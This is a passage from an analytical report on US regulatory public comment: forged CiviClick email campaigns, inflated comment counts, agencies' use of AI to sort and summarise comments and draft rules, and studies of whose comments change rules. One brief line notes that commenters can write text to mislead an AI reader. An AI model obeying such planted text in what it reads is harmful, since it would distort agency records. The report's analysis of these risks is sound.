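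The district's staff became suspicious because agenda items usually attract only a handful of comments. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, although an advocacy platform might send genuine messages that way too.

The cybersecurity team then contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had sent or authorised the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

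Three denials in five replies are enough to show that something went wrong, but not to conclude that three-fifths of the 20,000 emails, or 12,000, were forged. Even if the five replies were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample was probably not random, because people whose names were misused have more reason to reply than people who remember sending the email, and invented people can't reply at all.

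It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick calls itself an AI-powered platform, and Clevinger boasted in the interview of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" rather than form letters. The company did not respond to the newspaper before the first story appeared, but Clevinger later told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that it had not used AI in this campaign, while confirming that it sells AI tools for personalising messages. The denial is hard to check without the company's records, but it is plausible, because word-swapping or a form that lets people add their own sentence would also produce varied letters. The headline over the reprinted Los Angeles Times story goes further than the evidence. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district examined language patterns and metadata (data about how and when a message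 was sent) and found the emails suspect, but did not conclude that AI had written them.

Accounts of the case disagree on several other details.

| Detail | What the accounts give | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | "More than 20,000" or "tens of thousands" | Just over 20,000 through CiviClick |
| Senders contacted | Takemura gives 172, Planning Magazine roughly 175 | 172, which the other figure rounds |
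| Senders who denied it | "Three", "at least three" or "several" | Three of the five who replied |
| Margin of the vote | 7–5, but "one vote" according to Clevinger | 7–5, with one of the 13 members not voting |
| Effect of the rules | A ban on gas heaters, or targets and fees | Targets and fees, after an earlier and stricter draft |

### Did the emails decide the vote?

Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and people inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink and CiviClick were advertising their services. The insiders had no such motive, but they were inferring influence from an unusual volume of email, which a board can receive without changing its mind.

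The board faced pressure from many other sources. Klink mentioned almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules. Takemura reports that Southern California Gas and its allies had encouraged mayors to write, testify and pass resolutions. The US attorney in Los Angeles had warned the board that he would sue over bans or penalties on gas appliances, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Two days before the vote, Antonio Villaraigosa, a candidate for governor, asked the board to reject the rules, according to Harvey, a reporter for California Black Media. Supporters had sent thousands of comments too, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, a press release from the rules' advocates.

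In *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025), one of the members who voted no gives the cost to homeowners and small businesses as his reason. Cost was also the main theme of the emails, but mayors, estate agents and the Cost of Living Council were making the same argument, so his statement doesn't show whether he got it from the emails or from someone else.

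If one opponent had changed sides, the vote would have been a 6–6 tie. The emails therefore decided the outcome only if at least two members would otherwise have voted for the rules. Evidence for that would be a record of members' positions before the emails arrived, or private messages in which a member mentioned them. The volume of email doesn't show whether it changed any votes. The board sent the proposals back to a committee, and in March 2026 the district still had no timetable for returning to them.

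### Other local cases

In the San Francisco Bay Area, the Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features, to email members of the regional air district's board. The Bay Area Council, a business association whose members include Chevron and other oil companies, backs the coalition. According to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities* (2026), a press release from groups that support stricter air rules, the emails asked for studies of the rules' social and economic effects, which the district already carries out. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* then reported that residents denied sending them.

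At least 10 of the 85 emails, or about 12 per cent, went out without the named person's consent. This is stronger evidence than the South Coast replies because the total number of emails is known and the number of denials can only rise. It still doesn't establish whether AI wrote the emails. They went straight to board members instead of into a public docket, so outsiders could not have challenged them without the records request.

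In 2025, North Carolina officials received CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline. Takemura reports that two county commissioners replied to people they took to be constituents, but those people had not sent anything and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. Ohio regulators have done little about comments against clean energy submitted in the names of people who did not authorise them or do not exist, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

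In February 2026, Washington State lawmakers considered a tax on high incomes. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, reports tens of thousands of submissions against it through the legislature's website. The names on them included dozens of leaders of three unions that supported the tax, and a state senator who appeared twice. Wilson describes the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026) blames a system that is easy to manipulate. If a submission requires only a name and a choice of side, an ordinary script can file thousands, and AI adds little.

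Prosecutors have been slow to act. Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast emails. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes a letter in which 22 state and local officials asked for an investigation of both California campaigns. Sierra Club supported the rules, so its account is not neutral, but the officials ask the right questions, including who paid for the campaigns and whose names were used without consent. When Takemura reported on the South Coast case in March 2026, no formal investigation had begun.

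### Why totals mislead

Large numbers of comments are easy to misread even when none are forged. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted the comments that agencies have published on Regulations.gov. The yearly average was about 46,000 from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. Part of the early growth reflects agencies moving to the site, but the later rise is real and did not come from agencies opening more dockets.

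The period with the most comments began more than six years before ChatGPT appeared, which is evidence against blaming AI for the growth. Marcum and Paine attribute the totals to a small number of dockets that attract very large organised responses. Their data cover 62,432 rulemaking dockets and 19.77 million comments, an average of 317 per docket, but few dockets are close to that average. A year with two controversial rules can have several times as many comments as a year without them, even if interest in commenting on other rules has not grown. The FCC has its own comment system, and its 2017 docket alone received more comments than agencies have published across all 62,432 dockets in the data.

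Until September 2026, one person could also inflate a docket's displayed comment count on Regulations.gov without writing extra comments. When a commenter attached a file, the form asked how many people or organisations it represented. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the site accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the count. When they tested this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day.

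The flaw led reporters to write that a rule on federal grants had drawn 500,000 comments. The site displayed 496,606, but the agency had posted 164,654, which was still a very large response. For an order about maintenance on a single Airbus model, the site showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone inflated that figure, but they could think of no other explanation.

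The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 and later relabelled the count to show that it includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals, so the test docket still shows more than a million comments.

However, a gap between received and posted comments does not prove tampering. For an EPA rule on protected waters that closed in October, after the repair, the site showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. The agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

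### What checks can find

None of these counts separates AI-written comments from the rest, and a count that did would be hard to interpret because AI use doesn't determine whether a comment is genuine. Someone can send a genuine comment after asking a chatbot to turn rough notes into a clear letter, and a forger can write a false one by hand. Officials mostly need to know whether the named person approved the message.

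Reading a comment won't show whether the person named on it authorized it. In the South Coast case, language patterns and metadata raised suspicion, but the firmest evidence in both California cases came from asking the people named. Asking is slow, and most people don't reply. Advocates in Southern California have since published a search tool that lets residents look for their own names among the emails, which could produce many more answers than the district's 172 enquiries. Identity checks before submission would avoid the problem but put some people off commenting.

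None of the campaigns above targeted a rule on AI, but a similar campaign could easily overwhelm the other comments on one. A campaign as large as CiviClick's in Southern California would have outnumbered all the comments in the 40 federal AI dockets that Tran and colleagues examined. At $50 per million tokens, a model could write 20,000 different comments of 500 words each for about $670.

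## How agencies read comments, with and without AI

However easy comments become to write, an agency's staff still have to find and answer every significant point in them. For decades they did this largely by hand, with help from contractors and simple software. Several US agencies now use or test AI for parts of this work, and some officials want AI to write the rules as well.

### From the docket to the final rule

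Agencies receive comments through Regulations.gov, by email or on paper, and staff add them to the docket. According to Brookings, software then groups comments with similar wording so that staff read each form letter only once.

Next, analysts split each remaining comment into points and file each point under an issue, such as the cost estimate or the definition of a term. According to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled contractors photocopying comments and cutting them up to sort the pieces. Analysts then summarise the arguments under each issue for the engineers, economists and lawyers responsible for that part of the proposal. Those experts decide whether to change the rule, and they draft a response. Before publication, the agency's lawyers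 check that it has answered every objection a judge might call significant.

Suppose a docket holds 18,000 copies of three form letters and 2,000 individual letters. If each distinct text takes ten minutes, two people could sort the docket in about four weeks. If the sponsor had used AI to reword all 18,000 form letters, and the agency's software could no longer match them, the same two people would need nearly ten months.

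A contractor can hire more people to sort comments, but few people can judge whether an objection to a crash-test method is right, so agencies probably run out of expert time first. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation (DOT) had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, in about the first year of President Trump's second term.

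Agency experts who are short of time can't safely skip a technical comment from a company that is likely to sue. Jones and Ünel argue in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies already settle most of a rule before they ask for comments, and use their responses to protect it in court. If that is right, commenters who will never sue get the least attention, and AI agents that file many objections would worsen the imbalance that Wagner described.

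### What AI changes at each step

AI helps agencies most with sorting comments and handling duplicates. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has worked on a tool that groups comments by theme. *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*, an entry in HHS's list of AI projects, describes how staff use the groups to organise their reading.

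A tool like this might sort the 18,000 reworded letters back into three groups. If staff then read 100 letters from each group and all 2,000 individual ones, they would need about 380 hours instead of more than 3,300. CDC staff still read every comment, and HHS states in the entry that the law requires manual review. The 1946 Act requires only that an agency consider what people send, so another agency might decide that a sample is enough.

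A second CDC tool labels each comment's stance on a proposal. HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* traces the project to a 2023 proposal on foreign quarantine. CDC chose generative AI because a classifier trained on comments about one rule might not work on the next. But stance labels are of little use to agencies. A comment that supports a rule and points out an arithmetic error in it would be labeled as support, although the error is the part the agency has to answer.

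EPA has gone a step further. Its Region 8 office in Denver is piloting AI that summarises comments and drafts responses, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). EPA does not class this as a high-impact use because the output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. That is a generous reading, since an official who sees only the summary cannot weigh an argument it leaves out.

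AI is least dependable in the final legal check. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) points out that a lawyer can easily check an AI system's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but checking its claim that the rule fits every relevant decision would take about as much work as doing the research without AI.

### Which agencies use it

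Agencies have to publish inventories of their AI projects, such as the Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory*. More recently, SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from August.

| Agency | What the AI does | Reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | Labels comments as for, against or neutral | In use, August 2026 | SEJ |
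| CDC | Groups comments by theme | In development when HHS listed it | HHS |
| DOT | Sorts comments and detects their sentiment | In use, August 2026 | SEJ |
| EPA, Region 8 | Summarises comments and drafts responses | Pilot, April 2026 | National Law Review |
| EPA | Finds "substantive material" in comments | Not yet deployed, April 2026 | National Law Review |
| Labor | Summarises evaluation reports and public comments for its international bureau | Not yet deployed when listed | Department of Labor |

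A law firm's article in the National Law Review concludes that EPA's practical adoption of AI is more an aspiration than a reality. The evidence for the Department of Transportation also lacks detail. The department's *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* mentions a comment analyser only as an example of what AI could do. In July 2026, the deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said the department was already using AI to speed up rulemaking, according to Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026), but the article does not name a rule.

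DOT has the most ambitious plan for drafting. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how its version of Gemini, Google's AI model, could write a proposed rule. ProPublica reported the plan the next month, based on department records and interviews with six employees. Attendees remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The presenter entered a topic suggested by the audience, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

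Gregory Zerzan, DOT's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues, "We want good enough." A DOT employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. Zerzan called DOT the first agency "fully enabled" to write rules with AI. Two technology officials in the administration doubted his claim that DOT was leading a federal effort, and one called the claim marketing.

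Faster drafting would also affect commenters. If an agency proposed ten rules in the time it once took to propose one, commenters would face ten deadlines at once, and a company with AI agents could meet them more easily than a charity with two lawyers.

Other AI tools look for rules to repeal. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, planned to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. Thubron writes in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that the AI would analyse about 200,000 regulations. The same summer, DOGE presented a tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes documents that a legal group obtained. The tool recommended whether to keep, delete or partly delete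 each rule. The instructions made repeal "the default case", and staff who disagreed had to write down their reasons.

DOGE estimated that people took about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 comments and that SweetREX would cut this to 2.4 hours. But 36 hours allows about 1.3 seconds per comment, which is too short to read one. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the work often took weeks.

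It is unclear whether HUD wrote or repealed any rule because of SweetREX, and HUD's inventory does not list the tool. *FAR from the APA*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, repeats a report that DOGE used SweetREX to write every deregulatory measure at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but it names none of the measures. According to Ascher, the Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. A tool that looks for rules to repeal helps any industry that wants fewer rules, even one that never files a comment. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would be capture only if the industry had brought it about.

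### What an AI summary can lose

An AI summary could describe the main arguments in a docket accurately but leave out a rare one, like the objection that led the Supreme Court to suspend EPA's ozone plan. If only one of 10,000 comments makes the decisive point, and staff check the summary by reading 500 comments at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of seeing it.

Ascher doubts that agencies should use AI on large dockets if they cannot check the summaries without redoing the work, and suggests two ways to test an AI tool. An agency could run the tool on an old docket and compare the results with its original analysis, which would show how often the tool misses arguments that people found. It could also check summaries of a new docket against comments that staff already consider significant, but this would not reveal arguments that staff had also missed.

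Omissions can also be deliberate. According to Government Executive, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could tell an AI system to ignore every comment that mentions race. The instruction would take seconds to write, and an outsider reading the final rule might notice only that the agency had not answered those comments.

People miss arguments too, and agencies already rely on contractors' summaries, so a fair test of AI is whether it misses more than a tired contractor does. CDC's entry for its stance tool does not help answer this, because HHS lists documentation of the training and evaluation data as "missing or not available".

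Grouping comments by meaning largely solves the problem of reworded letters, because an agency has to answer each argument only once. Grouping does not show whether 18,000 people or one script sent the letters. The difference matters little in law, but a tool that sorts comments by stance would count 90 per cent of the docket as opposed to the rule, and an official might quote that figure. Invented evidence is harder to handle, because staff can check a comment's data but can seldom check a personal story.

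A commenter can also write text to mislead an AI reader.

### Whether courts will accept it

Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, expect trouble for agencies that approve AI output without real review. They cite DOGE's proposal to give a person 12 minutes to review each AI-written repeal. Courts already require agencies that rely on a mathematical model to explain and defend its assumptions. Ascher and Lewis would apply this requirement to AI, so an agency would have to explain which model it chose, what it told the model to do and how it checked the results. They also cite an appeals court's warning that an agency may break the law by depending on "severely skewed staff summaries" of comments.

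Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute said at the panel Government Executive covered that a court may be unable to tell whether an agency reasoned at all, because nobody may know how an AI system reached its answer.

Jones and Ünel think this overstates the legal barrier. The Act does not forbid AI, and a court mainly examines whether the agency based the final rule on evidence, answered the significant comments and gave coherent reasons. If it did, judges are unlikely to ask how it used AI unless something makes them suspicious. Courts are also reluctant to investigate a human official's thinking.

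Jones and Ünel are probably right about most cases. An unanswered objection is a greater risk to an agency than a judge who dislikes AI, and it would endanger a rule no matter who wrote the rule. Evidence of careless AI use could still tip a close case, as they acknowledge, and that evidence can become public. A lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants revealed that DOGE had asked ChatGPT to judge the grants in answers of under 120 characters.

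Commenters can look for such evidence earlier. In October 2025 environmental groups asked EPA to disclose any use of AI in its repeal of climate rules, according to Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025). Ascher thinks agencies probably must give a reasoned response to comments that argue, on legal or policy grounds, for disclosing AI use and any outside party that supplied the AI.

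### When a regulated company supplies the reader

The supplier of an agency's AI model matters most when the rule concerns AI, because companies that lobby on AI policy also sell the models that agencies use. Government Executive (2026) found 102 projects in the federal inventories that used a version of Microsoft's Copilot, and frequent mentions of Anthropic's Claude. Labor Department staff can use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for first drafts. DOT plans to draft rules with Google's model, and its road safety agency regulates the self-driving cars of Waymo, which Google's parent company owns.

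HHS gave ChatGPT to all its employees in September 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS*. That December, HHS (2025) asked the public for comments on AI in the health sector. Employees could have used ChatGPT to summarize the replies, but these events don't show that anyone did.

Agencies have faced a similar problem with human contractors, who may also work for companies with an interest in a rule. Contractors can disclose their other clients, but a model could pick up a slant in training that wouldn't appear in any contract. Caputo (2025) warns in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that officials may be unable to tell whether an AI system's decisions serve their interests. According to *FAR from the APA*, agencies usually buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial products, which give them little power to demand details of its training.

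The critics quoted on federal rulemaking offer anecdotes about bias rather than controlled tests. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told the panel he worried about Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company. Critics accuse Grok of echoing Musk's opinions, but even if it does, that would not show that it omits criticism of its maker when summarizing comments, or that Gemini or Claude would do the same for theirs.

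An agency could test a model for bias towards its maker without the maker's help. It could take 200 real comments on an AI rule, ask several companies' models to summarise them, then swap the company names in the comments and repeat the test many times, because a model's answers vary. If Gemini left out a complaint about Google more often than the same complaint about Microsoft, the agency would have evidence of bias. Swapping names would not expose a slant towards the whole industry, such as treating the cost of regulation as more serious than the harm it prevents. To find that, the agency would have to compare the models' summaries with summaries people wrote of the same comments.

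## Whether public comments change rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gives people a right to comment on a proposed rule, but an agency can read every comment and still publish the rule unchanged. AI agents that make comments cheaper to produce therefore help a company only if comments change rules. Researchers have tried to measure this effect for nearly thirty years.

### Whose comments agencies act on

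According to Tran and colleagues, Marissa Golden's 1998 study of participation in rulemaking and David Nixon and colleagues' 2002 study of submissions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) describes Golden as one of those who thought agencies seldom made major changes for anyone after the comment period. Golden and Nixon's team had much less data than later researchers.

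Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. Business influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of commenters. In related work on 40 rules from four agencies, people read every comment and compared the draft rule with the final one. Rules tended to change in the direction commenters asked for.

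These studies show only an association. Businesses may have won more often because they were powerful, because their comments were better, or because they asked for changes the agency already wanted. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention.

What a commenter asks for also matters. Shapiro found in *When Will They Listen?* that agencies made a change more than half the time when a comment only asked them to clarify the wording, and significantly less often when it asked for a change in policy. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed policy because of them. A large number of successful comments can therefore produce mostly small changes.

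The largest study of money and comments is *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, a working paper by Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024). They collected all 264,709 comments on the rules that implemented the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial regulation law passed after the 2008 crisis. They identified more than 6,000 organisations among the commenters and measured their wealth. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and text from their comments was more likely to appear in the preamble of the final rule, where the agency explains its decision. Organisations with more members had no such advantage.

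The researchers then estimated how much of the link between wealth and success could be explained by the quality of the comments. Legal and technical sophistication explained a large share of it, while campaign donations and total lobbying spending did not. If that is right, money helps at this stage mainly by paying for expertise, and agents could make some of that expertise much cheaper.

Their example is a rule on debit card fees. Congress had exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets from a cap on these fees, but small banks feared that the cap would become the market norm. They asked the Federal Reserve to require separate rates for exempt banks, and it did not. Its officials had met individually with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, but with no small bank. The meetings may explain the outcome, or officials may have thought the idea unworkable.

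Being mentioned in a rule's preamble is a weak measure of a comment's success, because the preamble is not binding and agencies often repeat an argument there in order to reject it. Carpenter and colleagues describe two earlier studies of SEC rules whose results differed with the measure used. Ban and You found that organisations with more lobbying resources seemed more likely to have the SEC mention them by name in the preamble. Rashin looked at whether commenters secured policy changes and found no relationship with resources.

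Kinnard (2026) found something similar for members of Congress who commented on SEC proposals between 2010 and 2022. The SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs or majority-party members than to others, and it responded more to better comments. But Kinnard also measured response by citations, which don't necessarily show that the SEC did what a commenter asked.

Companies can also speak through other organisations. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand et al., 2021) linked grants from companies' charitable foundations to comments on federal rules. Soon after a nonprofit received a grant, it became more likely to comment on the same rules as the donor, and its comments resembled the donor's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. The agency's discussion of the final rule also resembled a company's comment more closely when that company's grantees had commented too. Companies may prefer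 to fund groups that already agree with them, so the grants need not have changed anyone's opinion. But an official who reads both comments may count them as two independent views.

### Mass campaigns

Researchers have found that form letters have much less influence. Steven Balla and colleagues studied 22 EPA rules and 1,049 campaigns, each a batch of form letters tied to one organisation. The EPA was more likely to refer to the longer, more sophisticated comments that groups sent than to the form letters. Changes to the rules, such as how many companies they covered and when they took effect, also matched the sophisticated comments more closely.

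The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord describes this study in *Policy Influence* and thinks it makes the wrong comparison. The Sierra Club's lawyers may write a technical comment while its digital team collects form letters for the same campaign. Judge-Lord therefore grouped organisations into coalitions and checked, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it wanted.

Judge-Lord found little evidence that mass campaigns directly made coalitions more successful. However, members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when advocacy groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions with more legislators on their side did better. The legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, although public interest groups ran most of the mass campaigns. Judge-Lord also warns that groups may decide whether to run a campaign based on their chances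 of winning. If they run campaigns when they expect to lose, a campaign that helped a little could appear to have had no effect.

### From citation to changed text

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) distinguishes comments that agencies answer from comments that lead to changes. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and compared the comments that agencies cited with changes to the binding text. Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the citations came without a responsive change. Tran and colleagues report that agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will survive in court, while keeping control of the policy.

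This weakens any study that treats citations as influence. But the remaining third doesn't measure influence either, since the agency might have made some of those changes anyway. A company that likes a proposal may also urge the agency to resist the proposal's critics, in which case it gets what it wants if the text stays the same.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, found more influence. They gathered 42.3 million comments on rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, then used language models to split proposals into provisions, comments into claims, and final rules into replies. Agencies agreed with 25 per cent of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11 per cent and disagreed with 35 per cent. When an agency modified a provision, it took wording directly from 10.8 per cent of the matched comments and adopted the substance of another 11.8 per cent in its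 own words. For provisions that were new in the final rule, the shares were 26 and 32 per cent.

Those percentages leave out the provisions that agencies did not modify or add. In the 6,954 dockets where Spangher and colleagues could compare both versions, agencies left 80,246 provisions unchanged, dropped 70,279 and modified only 12,466, or about 8 per cent. If claims were spread evenly over a proposal, fewer than one in a hundred would end up word for word in a modified provision. The true figure is probably higher, because commenters concentrate on a few provisions. The measure also misses valuable wins in which an agency deletes a requirement after an objection, because the agency adopts none of the objector's words.

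Fan and Yao looked more closely at one agency, the EPA. They took 36 rulemakings, most of them prominent, and broke the proposals into obligations, meaning single duties such as a deadline or an emission limit. Twenty-nine of the rulemakings yielded 12,243 obligations. The researchers matched 70,075 comments to these and checked what became of each obligation.

EPA revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the rest. Among obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Controversial rules may attract more comments and also change more, without the comments causing the change. The side commenters took also made no clear difference. EPA revised 62.3 per cent of the obligations that drew at least one opponent and 68.3 per cent of those that drew at least one supporter.

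Only 684 obligations drew any matched comment, while EPA revised about 6,300. Even if it had revised all 684, roughly nine in ten of the revised obligations would have had no matched comment. This is strong evidence that agencies have many other reasons to change a proposal. But the comparison probably understates the role of comments, because more than half of EPA's comments consist only of an attachment, and Fan and Yao recovered text from just 1,634 of these. Companies often send their technical comments as attachments, so the study must have missed many of the comments most likely to discuss a particular obligation.

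### Why influence is hard to measure

Most of these studies compare a proposed rule with the final one, but lobbying can succeed before a rule is proposed. Yackee describes research on 36 Department of Transportation rules that began with an advance notice. Early commenters influenced what the agency later proposed and stopped some rules they did not want. Studies that compare proposals with final rules miss the rules stopped at that stage. When a proposal already gives the industry everything it asked for, these studies can also make it appear that comments had no effect.

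Agencies also plan for the lobbying they expect. Rachel Augustine Potter found that agencies under pressure from interest groups strategically proposed complicated rules and set short comment periods, according to a summary of her work by the Niskanen Center, a think tank. If few comments succeed on such a rule, that may be because the agency designed it to resist them.

Rules also change after the comment period. According to Yackee, the text of contested rules that interest groups lobbied the White House about between 2005 and 2011 changed by an average of 18 per cent during the final White House review. A researcher who compared only the proposal and the final rule could credit the comments with those changes. Some rules have no comment period. In *Access Denied*, a Union of Concerned Scientists report, Minovi and Choiniere (2025) counted 182 rules that skipped the comment period, out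 of roughly 600 final rules that six science agencies issued in the first six months of the second Trump administration.

A rule may change in the way a comment requested without the comment being the cause. Suppose an agency proposes to give companies six months to test a product, then learns from its own engineers that the tests take a year. Forty companies ask for twelve months and the final rule allows twelve, but the agency would have made this change without their comments. To rule this out, a researcher would need evidence of what the agency planned before it read the comments, such as internal drafts, or an experiment that randomly chose which groups got help with commenting.

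Similar wording is also a poor guide to meaning, since a single added character can extend a deadline from 30 days to 300. Fan and Yao first used software to measure how closely each final obligation resembled the proposed one, and it classed 58 of 116 heavily discussed obligations as lightly edited. When they read the pairs without seeing the software's results, they put only 15 in that group. The software had counted real changes in what companies must do as light edits.

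Different ways of matching text also give very different totals. Spangher and colleagues report that agencies dropped 43 per cent of proposed provisions, while Fan and Yao report that EPA dropped under 2 per cent. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* gives a third figure in its title. Much of the gap must come from how similar two sentences have to be before a researcher treats them as the same provision, because it is unlikely that such a wide gap comes from the studies covering different rules.

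Fan and Yao's most surprising result shows how fragile such findings can be. Of the lightly edited obligations, 87 per cent had drawn comments mostly from organisations, compared with 57 per cent of the substantially changed ones. This could mean that organisations mostly win small corrections, as Shapiro's results suggest. But the result rests on 15 obligations and on guesses, based on comment titles, about which commenters were organisations. Under a stricter method, organisations wrote most of the comments on only 4 of 111 obligations, too few to compare.

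### What commenters cite in AI dockets

Tran and colleagues studied AI policy directly. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model", which returned 208 results, and narrowed these to the 40 dockets they studied. Where comments were not public, they filed freedom of information requests. After they removed short comments, near-identical letters and additional attachments, 2,664 comments remained.

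The researchers wanted to know what evidence each commenter gave regulators. They marked the citations in 101 comments by hand, then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract the citations from every comment. Tested against the hand-marked set, the model found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citation sentences, links and references, and about a fifth of what it returned was wrong. The researchers classified 54 per cent of the 26,540 cited sources as websites, 20 per cent as research articles, 19 per cent as government documents and 6 per cent as legal sources.

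Longer comments usually cite more sources, so the comparison holds length constant. It also adjusts for organisations that commented many times and for differences between dockets. The first column of numbers below gives the estimates for a comment of typical length, and the others show how often each group cited a given kind of source relative to businesses.

| Commenter | Citations in a typical-length comment | All sources, relative to business | Research articles | Legal sources |
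|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 3.33 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.32 | about 3.4 | 2.20 |
| University | 9.6 | 2.40 | about 8 | 1.19 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.15 | 5.57 | 2.84 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The differences from business in trade associations' research citations, and in the legal citations of universities and government bodies, could be chance.

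Businesses provided less evidence per comment than any other group except individuals, and more than half of their citations were to websites. If information capture simply meant burying a regulator in technical material, businesses should have provided the most. They also did not cite their own work unusually often. Slightly over half of all commenters cited their own work at least once, and 38 commenters made 55 per cent of all self-citations. Of those 38, thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. Universities and civil society organisations can clearly put technical evidence on AI in front of regulators. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture.

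Comparing comments of equal length leaves out volume, which was Wendy Wagner's main worry. Under Tran and colleagues' estimates, a comment twice as long contains about 2.4 times as many citations. A business comment twice as long as a university's would therefore cite about as many sources but take the agency twice as long to read. The results show how densely each group cites, but not which group took up most of the agency's time.

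Citations also miss the information that gives AI companies their advantage. A developer may cite nothing when it describes how its own model behaved in unpublished tests, though no university could supply the same facts. The researchers studied only the main document, so they would have removed a test report attached as a second file.

Businesses rarely cited law, while trade associations, which often represent them, cited it 3.33 times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their experience and leave the legal case to their associations. The civil society figures may also include some industry views, if AI companies give to nonprofits in the way Bertrand and colleagues found elsewhere.

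The study's most important limitation is that the researchers could not test whether agencies paid more attention to comments with more citations, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. They cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, which suggests that evidence helps. But citation counts may not measure how useful that evidence is, because a regulator may learn more from one unpublished safety test than from ten published articles.

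### What agents would gain from each kind of filing

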